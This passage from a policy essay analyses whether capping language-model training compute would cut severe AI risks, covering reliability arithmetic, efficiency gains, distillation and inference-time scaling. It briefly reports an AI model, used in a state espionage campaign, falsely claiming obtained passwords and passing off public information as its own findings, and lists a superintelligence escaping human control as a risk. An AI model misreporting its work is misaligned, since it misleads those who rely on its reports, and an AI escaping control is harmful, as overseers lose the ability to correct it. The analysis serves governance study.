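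Capability matters much more in a long project than in a single answer. Suppose all 32 steps have to succeed, each independently of the others and with only one try:

| Success on one step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

A drop from 99% to 90% would be hard to notice in one answer, but it would turn a project that usually works into one that almost never does. This is the best reason to think that limiting capability reduces the most severe risks. Real attackers can retry a step when they can tell it failed, so the true effect is smaller than in the table.

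By the same arithmetic, good advice may not be enough. If a beginner succeeds at one physical step only 5% of the time, and the model can't help with that step, then perfect advice on every other step still gives the whole project at most a 5% chance of success.

Anthropic believes that hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude in a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 companies and agencies, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work over several days, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as its own discovery. A more reliable model would have made the campaign more effective. People also prioritized the targets and supervised the work, so the model was only part of the project.

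The harm of a single output is hard to define for a project like this. If one of the 850 answers had been missing, the user could have asked again or looked it up, so the harm of almost every answer is close to zero, even though the harm of all 850 together may be very large. The second premise is therefore much more plausible as a statement about projects than about outputs. It also doesn't help decide which of the 850 answers to block, since most of them would be useful to any biology student.

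### Which harms a capability limit would reduce

Suppose a law did succeed in keeping language models less capable than they would otherwise be. The likely effect on different harms would be roughly this:

| Harm | Likelihood | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a dangerous pathogen | Falls | The project needs a lot of correct expert advice |
| AI agents break into a well-defended network | Falls | Many difficult steps have to succeed |
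| A superintelligence escapes human control | Falls | The danger requires very high capability |
| An expert misuses a specialized biology or chemistry model | Hardly changes | The model needs little training compute |
| A false report from a trusted account causes a panic | Hardly changes | The account matters more than the writing |
| A criminal steals passwords with a phishing email | Hardly changes | Weak models already write convincing emails |
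| An agent with too much access deletes a database | Hardly changes or rises | One command is enough, and weaker agents make more mistakes |
| Someone acts on wrong medical or technical advice | Rises | Weaker models give more wrong answers |

The gravest harms are mostly in the rows where the likelihood falls, as the strongest form of the premise predicts. But the premise requires a limit on how severe harm can be, not just a lower likelihood of it. Five people in the laboratory trial finished the central tasks without AI, so even a ban on language models wouldn't reduce the chance of success at such work to zero. The harms in the fourth row can be as grave as those in the first, and a cap designed for language models would hardly affect them.

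How much the last row rises depends on how far the law limits capability. If a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, the MMLU-Pro slope implies that one trained with a tenth of the compute would be wrong about 4% of the time, and one trained with a thousandth, about 18%. For the homeowner with the flooded basement, who catches half of all wrong answers, the expected harm would rise from $10 to about $22 with a tenth of the compute and about $90 with a thousandth. Models have also improved outside exams. According to Constantin, the share of false claims on a set of deliberately difficult questions fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. A strict enough cap would mean giving up gains of that kind.

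People might trust a worse model less. If the homeowner learned to catch 95% of the wrong answers instead of half, the expected loss from the model that is wrong 18% of the time would be only about $9.

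## Algorithmic efficiency: the same capability for less training compute

Some harms require a capable model. A cap on training compute can reduce them only if models under the cap stay weak, which is unlikely because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Models that share the same methods and data lie roughly on a rising line when capability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale. When methods or data improve, the line moves to the left, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The factor by which the compute falls is called the compute-efficiency gain. A developer who uses the same amount of compute as before gets a more capable model.

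In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, K = m ln C + b, better methods raise b. If b rises by Δb, then ln C can fall by Δb/m without any change in K, so the gain is

g = e^(Δb/m)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, or g × C. If methods have become ten times as efficient since some reference date, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, because the same model would have taken 10^26 FLOP at that date. The gain can be very large over long periods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

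A cap limits C but not g. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, then after t years a model trained right at the cap C* has an effective compute of

C* × r^t

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) to the capability of leading models. At 0.3 units a year, a developer with fixed compute would still get from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's in three and a half years.

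*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on compute grows exponentially with developers whose spending stays constant. The second group keeps improving because it benefits from the same advances in methods and chips. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of test questions a model gets right, but the bigger spenders stay ahead forever on some measures without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The first kind of measure is the relevant one for a regulator who fears a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and models trained under a compute cap could get closer to that limit every year, however far ahead larger models would have been.

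### Progress at the frontier and catching up

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. Frontier progress is how fast the best developers increase what they can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Catch-up is usually faster because later developers know the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of the model they want to match.

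Such measures can differ widely, as data collected by Mertens and colleagues show. Between early 2023 and late 2024, advances shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Over about two years, the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15% shrank by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. These last two figures track whichever developer reached that score with the least compute.

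If somebody has already trained a dangerous model, the speed of catch-up determines how soon others can match it with less compute than the cap allows. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, any frontier capability is likely to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

If a worldwide cap took effect before anyone trained a dangerous model, developers would have no such model to copy, so progress at the frontier would matter more. MIRI's treaty falls somewhere in between because it would leave existing models in use, and developers could learn from those when training smaller ones unless inspectors refused to approve the runs.

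### How fast efficiency is growing

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others produced the best-known estimate by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, which people usually round to 3.

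The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a higher figure. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average slope m of 0.168, this means that efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which of the three Llama families supplies the slope. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50.

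Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, measured catch-up more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index combining several benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. For 2023 to 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across levels was about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

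Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed all of these in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks that distinguished 2022 models are too easy for 2025 models. With few models at each capability level, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. One level on Scher's index gave a rate of about 30,000-fold a year.

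Grok 4 and GPT-5 also came from different companies, and part of the gap between them was presumably due to a long-standing difference in the companies' skill. The 2024 model assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the published one.

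The estimates also cover different stages of training. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, while Scher's figures include models trained in post-training to reason at length before answering. These models do better on tests partly because they compute for longer on each question (discussed in "Inference-time compute: capability added after training"), so counting only their training compute overstates their efficiency.

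Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. A gain measured on benchmarks therefore may not carry over to a skill developers have not trained for, such as troubleshooting work with viruses.

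Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that efficiency in some skills has barely changed. Using several thousand models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the highest score that developers could normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the boundary fitted to older models also held for newer ones, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics it kept moving up. These results are more favourable to a compute cap than the other estimates, but a regulator can't tell in advance whether efficiency in a dangerous skill will keep improving, as it did in mathematics, or barely change.

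### What happens to a fixed cap

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor r each year, the capability comes within a fixed limit C* after

t = log(C₀/C*) / log r

years. The table gives two cases. In the first, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the American reporting threshold, falls to the European threshold of 10^25. In the second, the capability of the 400-billion-parameter example model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls to MIRI's limit of 10^24.

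| Yearly gain | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 3.6 × 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 5.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 10.5 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a compute cap that nobody updated would stop protecting against a known danger within a few years. The energy needed to ignite methane, by contrast, doesn't change, so an intrinsically safe circuit stays safe as technology improves.

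### Where the gains come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms can account for a gain that large, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

The biggest known change in design was the earlier switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. LSTMs, which were the leading language models until about 2017, read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of it. The Transformer, which all of today's leading language models use in some form, lets the network look back directly at every earlier token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed later improvements from a small Transformer one at a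 time to see how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half of the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, reaches a similar view. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla advice on splitting compute between parameters and tokens, it credits changes to the core design with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. It checks this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware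 accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the hardware for 2.5, a better learning algorithm for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Better data seems to matter more than better design, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and making the same switch in design helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection started from a copy of much of the web and trained a program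 to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

Making both switches together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, about half the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han say this may be too low because they trained only small models, used fairly easy tests, and left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts. They also think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text along with the good.

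In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. This saving is possible only because someone has already trained the teacher. A developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train can use distillation to copy that model with much less compute, but not to get a better model out of another 10^25 FLOP.

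Distillation is a loophole in a compute cap if regulators leave out the teacher's training compute, as the European guidelines do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep capable models below legal thresholds. Aguirre's counting method closes the loophole in principle. But to enforce it, inspectors would have to trace the source of a student model's training text, and text carries no reliable record of which model wrote it.

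### Gains that grow with scale

Defenders of a low cap can point to another finding by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A 2026 revision changed these figures to 7.9 and 29.

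The Transformer needs less compute than the LSTM to reach the same capability, and this advantage grows with compute. By the first version's figures, it grew by a factor of about 2.6 for a tenfold increase in compute. If a future invention behaved the same way, its advantage over today's methods would be about 18 times as large at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP as at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A low cap would therefore reduce the benefit of new methods as well as limit compute.

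This also changes how we should interpret the historical estimates. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and trained larger models every year. A researcher comparing each year's models with LSTMs would have measured steady progress in efficiency, because the advantage of that single switch kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla advice account for 88% of the gain they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress in efficiency depended on growing compute, and a cap on compute would slow that progress.

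The evidence comes from very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. To explain the progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines about five orders of magnitude further, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls such an extrapolation heroic, and a small error in either slope would greatly change the result.

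Even if the extrapolation is right, a developer could use the whole 3,360-fold gain under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 77 times the amount of compute at which the extrapolation ends. The limit could prevent only the extra benefit that these or later inventions bring above 10^24 FLOP.

Not all gains have to favor large models, either. Researchers have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because their employers kept building larger models. If the law stopped that growth, they would have good reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. Patel and Han suspect that better-filtered data already helps small models more. Distillation also lets a small model benefit from a method that works only in a large one, as long as the large one exists.

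A cap might still make new methods harder to discover. Some ideas look promising in small experiments but fail in large models, and others may help only in large ones, so researchers need big experiments to find out which ideas work at that scale. Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), argues that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress for this reason. The size of this effect depends on what the law restricts. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, according to Epoch AI, and a limit on the size of each training run would still let a developer run as many smaller experiments as it could afford.

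### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each new generation of its GPT models with about 100 times as much compute as the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published either figure, so this is an outside estimate, though Epoch AI considers it very likely.

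GPT-5 was nevertheless much better, scoring 0.56 units higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues. At the average Llama slope, closing that gap by scaling alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training so much more productive that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would have produced an equally good model. OpenAI probably didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken more time,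 experiments and data than it could spare with competitors close behind.

A cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable of the two. A defender of the cap could reply that the figures cover only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A larger model may also have generated some of GPT-5's training data. Aguirre's count would include that model but leave out failed trial models, so even the strictest proposal would miss much of the compute used to develop GPT-5.

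Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require more total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, compute would again be a better guide to which OpenAI model is most capable, though each FLOP would still yield more capability than before.

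### Lowering the cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency improves, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to divide the cap by r every year:

C*(t) = C*(0) / r^t

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall within four years below the 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP used to train GPT-J, the small model behind the Eliza chatbot. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^21. A cap that low would apply to far more companies and universities than one that affects only the largest developers.

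The regulator would also have to know r. If the true gain is tenfold a year and the regulator assumes threefold, the cap will be 37 times too high after three years. If the regulator makes the opposite mistake, the cap will be 37 times too low and will stop projects that pose no new danger. Both rates are well inside Anson Ho's 80% interval.

Smaller training runs are also harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10,000 H100 chips today would need only about 1,000 in two years, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and at full speed these perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Training on those chips for a year would be enough to reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today after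 about five years of threefold yearly gains, or a little over two years of tenfold gains.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a compute limit works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch and every model below the limit is safe. Both conditions become harder to meet as algorithms become more efficient. If progress continues unchecked, Barnett argues, compute limits will probably become unworkable at some point, for example when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to watch almost everyone who owns a powerful computer.

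### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow the growth in efficiency by restricting research. MIRI's treaty includes such restrictions, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people are currently able to advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret program might expose the program.

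Barnett also describes how this could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centers is unlikely to let them into a classified research program. Restrictions on people would also be much less effective once AI systems could carry out the research themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close that is. They ask when AI systems could keep speeding up their own development with no growth in human labor or training compute, which is the situation a cap would create. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, but they find that the effect has been growing and don't rule out it reaching 15% soon.

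A ban on research into algorithms would also fail to slow much of the progress if most of it comes from data. To slow that part, governments would have to restrict ordinary work such as filtering web pages and paying experts to write practice problems. The same work makes harmless models cheaper to train and more accurate, so the public would lose some of those benefits.

Barnett considers past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because a government can't make researchers forget a method. Even a strict ban would only keep efficiency from rising further. Barnett recommends that governments prepare now, by tracking AI chips and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, so that they can still impose limits later. Barnett thinks waiting for a clear warning is risky, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, and nobody knows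 how far AI chips can spread before governments lose control of them.

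## Inference-time compute: capability added after training

Even if governments stopped all research into better training methods, finished models could become more capable, because users can let a model compute for longer on each problem. Longer computation doesn't change the model's weights, so a cap on training compute doesn't limit it.

### How a finished model uses more computation

A language model with N parameters does about 2N FLOP of arithmetic for every token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult calculation. To do more computation on a hard problem, it has to write more tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so each step can build on earlier ones and the model can correct its mistakes. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics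 tests, reasoning models match ordinary models of similar scale trained with ten times the compute.

Users can also run a model many times on the same problem and choose among the results. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes two common ways to choose. In best-of-N, a person or program scores all N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting keeps the most frequent answer.

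Agents combine long reasoning with repeated attempts. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. It can repeat this for hours or days.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is then 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

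For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. A model whose p is ten times lower can therefore catch up by making ten times as many attempts. This quickly becomes impractical as the gap grows. The untrained sampler from the earlier example, which has a 10^−470 chance of writing a particular 100-token text, would need about 3 × 10^470 attempts.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 0.001, but it would still solve only one problem in 1,000 after 3,000 attempts at each.

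Extra attempts help only if somebody can recognize a correct one. If p is 0.001, 3,000 attempts contain about three correct answers and 2,997 wrong ones. Majority voting would usually pick a wrong answer if the same mistake turned up more than three times. If a checking program accepted every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, it would pass about 33 answers, 30 of them wrong. A user who picked one of the 33 at random would be right about 9% of the time. To be right half the time, the user would need a checker that accepts only one in 1,000 wrong answers.

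*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback matters. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let six models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. They sometimes told the model whether an answer was correct and sometimes only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made much less difference in mathematics and programming, where the models could run code.

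Even 9.3 points is an overestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. A user without an answer key would have to work out which submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, the success rate fell on most of the benchmarks.

Repeated attempts weaken a cap on training compute much more for software attacks than for biological weapons. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries may be good enough. But if they asked a model for 3,000 pathogen designs, they would have to test them in a laboratory.

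### Agents on long projects

The strongest argument for limiting capability was that a project with 32 steps succeeds only 3% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success. But if an agent can tell that a step has failed and retry it once, its chance of success rises to 99% on each step and 72% on the whole project. With three tries per step, the project succeeds 97% of the time. So a fairly modest amount of extra computation could undo the effect of a large drop in reliability, as long as a failed step does no lasting damage, such as alerting a network's defenders.

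AISI has tested agents on a 32-step simulated attack that British and American agencies also used to test Kimi K3. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The 400-billion-parameter example model would need about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to write that many tokens, which would take one H100 roughly seven hours at full speed. Training the model took 1.5 million times as much compute.

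Tests with small token budgets can therefore miss what a model is able to do. AISI estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. With the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the length had doubled about every 4.7 months as developers released new models. At that pace, new models would take about 13 months to match the sevenfold gain from the 20-fold increase in the limit.

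Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens, though. In AISI's earlier tests on hacking tasks, success rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points.

The benefit also depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that other researchers typically use with much larger ones:

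| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

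TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro show small gains partly because their typical token budgets are already large. That doesn't explain why using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. If so, it would improve hacking more than the reliability of medical advice.

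### Buying capability at deployment

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives two arguments that inference-time compute undermines rules based on training compute. First, people can make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it instead of when they train it. Second, developers can use compute-intensive reasoning to produce training data for a better model of similar size.

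Ord, a researcher at Oxford, bases the argument about deployment on earlier studies, which found that ten times the inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. This suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute would be equivalent to raising a model's training compute by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. MIRI proposes capping training at 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre at 10^27, so a developer could obey MIRI's cap and still reach, on some problems, the performance that Aguirre's allows.

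Using ten thousand times the usual inference compute would be practical for a single problem. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 96 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about half an hour on one H100 at full speed. Few people could use that much compute on every question they ask, but a criminal may need to do so for only one.

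The main obstacle, as Ord acknowledges, is that many techniques plateau, after which more inference no longer helps. A model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't use 100,000 times the usual amount of inference well. But developers were quickly raising these plateaus. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model learned in training but still has to supply inference compute for every task, which should give regulators some reassurance. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. In this respect, inference compute is more like energy than training compute is, because each task uses it up.

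But the supply of chip-hours is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure.

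The two growth rates differ because an agent's speed depends on more than arithmetic. Each request in Epoch AI's calculation adds about 1,000 new tokens to a stored text of 262,000 tokens, so the chips also need a lot of fast memory and fast connections to one another. In this calculation, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, although its advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. These capacities are theoretical. When Epoch AI checked the figure for a GB300 running Kimi K3, the real throughput was about half the theoretical one.

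If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow 20-fold in about two years. The world could then run as many agents as before with 20 times the tokens each, the increase that raised AISI's estimate from 2 hours to 14. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### How much inference replaces how much training

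In August 2026, during a fellowship with MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument about deployment. The analysis uses published results on four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (a school mathematics competition), Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight groups by how many tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

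In every half-year period with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then leveled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests they also kept improving up to a higher token count. But the gain from additional tokens did not consistently grow from one period to the next, and on AIME it shrank.

Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by training compute. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, so the best results required a lot of training compute and a lot of tokens. This supports the idea that training compute limits what inference can add, but it isn't conclusive, because models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods.

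Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much extra inference can make up for less training compute by comparing how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to compensate.

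The token counts give a lower figure, because 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens. Both 1.16 and 1.4 fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023, so the mistake doesn't change the general conclusion. But the corrected figure makes inference a better substitute for training than the analysis reports. At 1.16, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in inference would be worth about 3.4 orders of training compute instead of 2.8, if the model didn't reach a plateau first.

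Neither number is very precise. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so a model in one group could have 3 to 32 times the training compute of a model in the other. Most of the training compute figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders.

Tokens are also not FLOP. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens costs less. If developers follow the Chinchilla advice, a model with a tenth of the training compute has a little under a third of the parameters. Writing 14.4 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.4 times as many FLOP, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. (This ignores the work of looking back at earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text and would raise the cost of long reasoning.)

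An exchange rate in orders of magnitude also doesn't show how unequal the two amounts of compute are. Cutting training compute from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same Chinchilla sizes, the extra tokens on GPQA Diamond take about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming the token counts are totals for the whole test, as they appear to be. A developer could run the entire test almost 40 million times before the extra tokens used up the training compute saved. A company with a billion users therefore has good reason to train the larger model, but someone who needs a few difficult answers does not.

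### Two models from the same developer

The models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and presumably used similar methods for both. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller model took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one 4.9 × 10^24, about nine times as much. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have allowed the smaller model and banned the larger.

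Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher than the smaller one at every token budget. More reasoning usually helped both. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks.

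The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the easier ones are simple enough for the smaller model to score well without extra reasoning. If dangerous projects resemble the harder benchmarks, a cap on training compute would also reduce what an attacker could gain from inference. This is the analysis's most favorable finding for a cap, but it rests on two models, and each slope is calculated from only two points, the scores at low and high effort.

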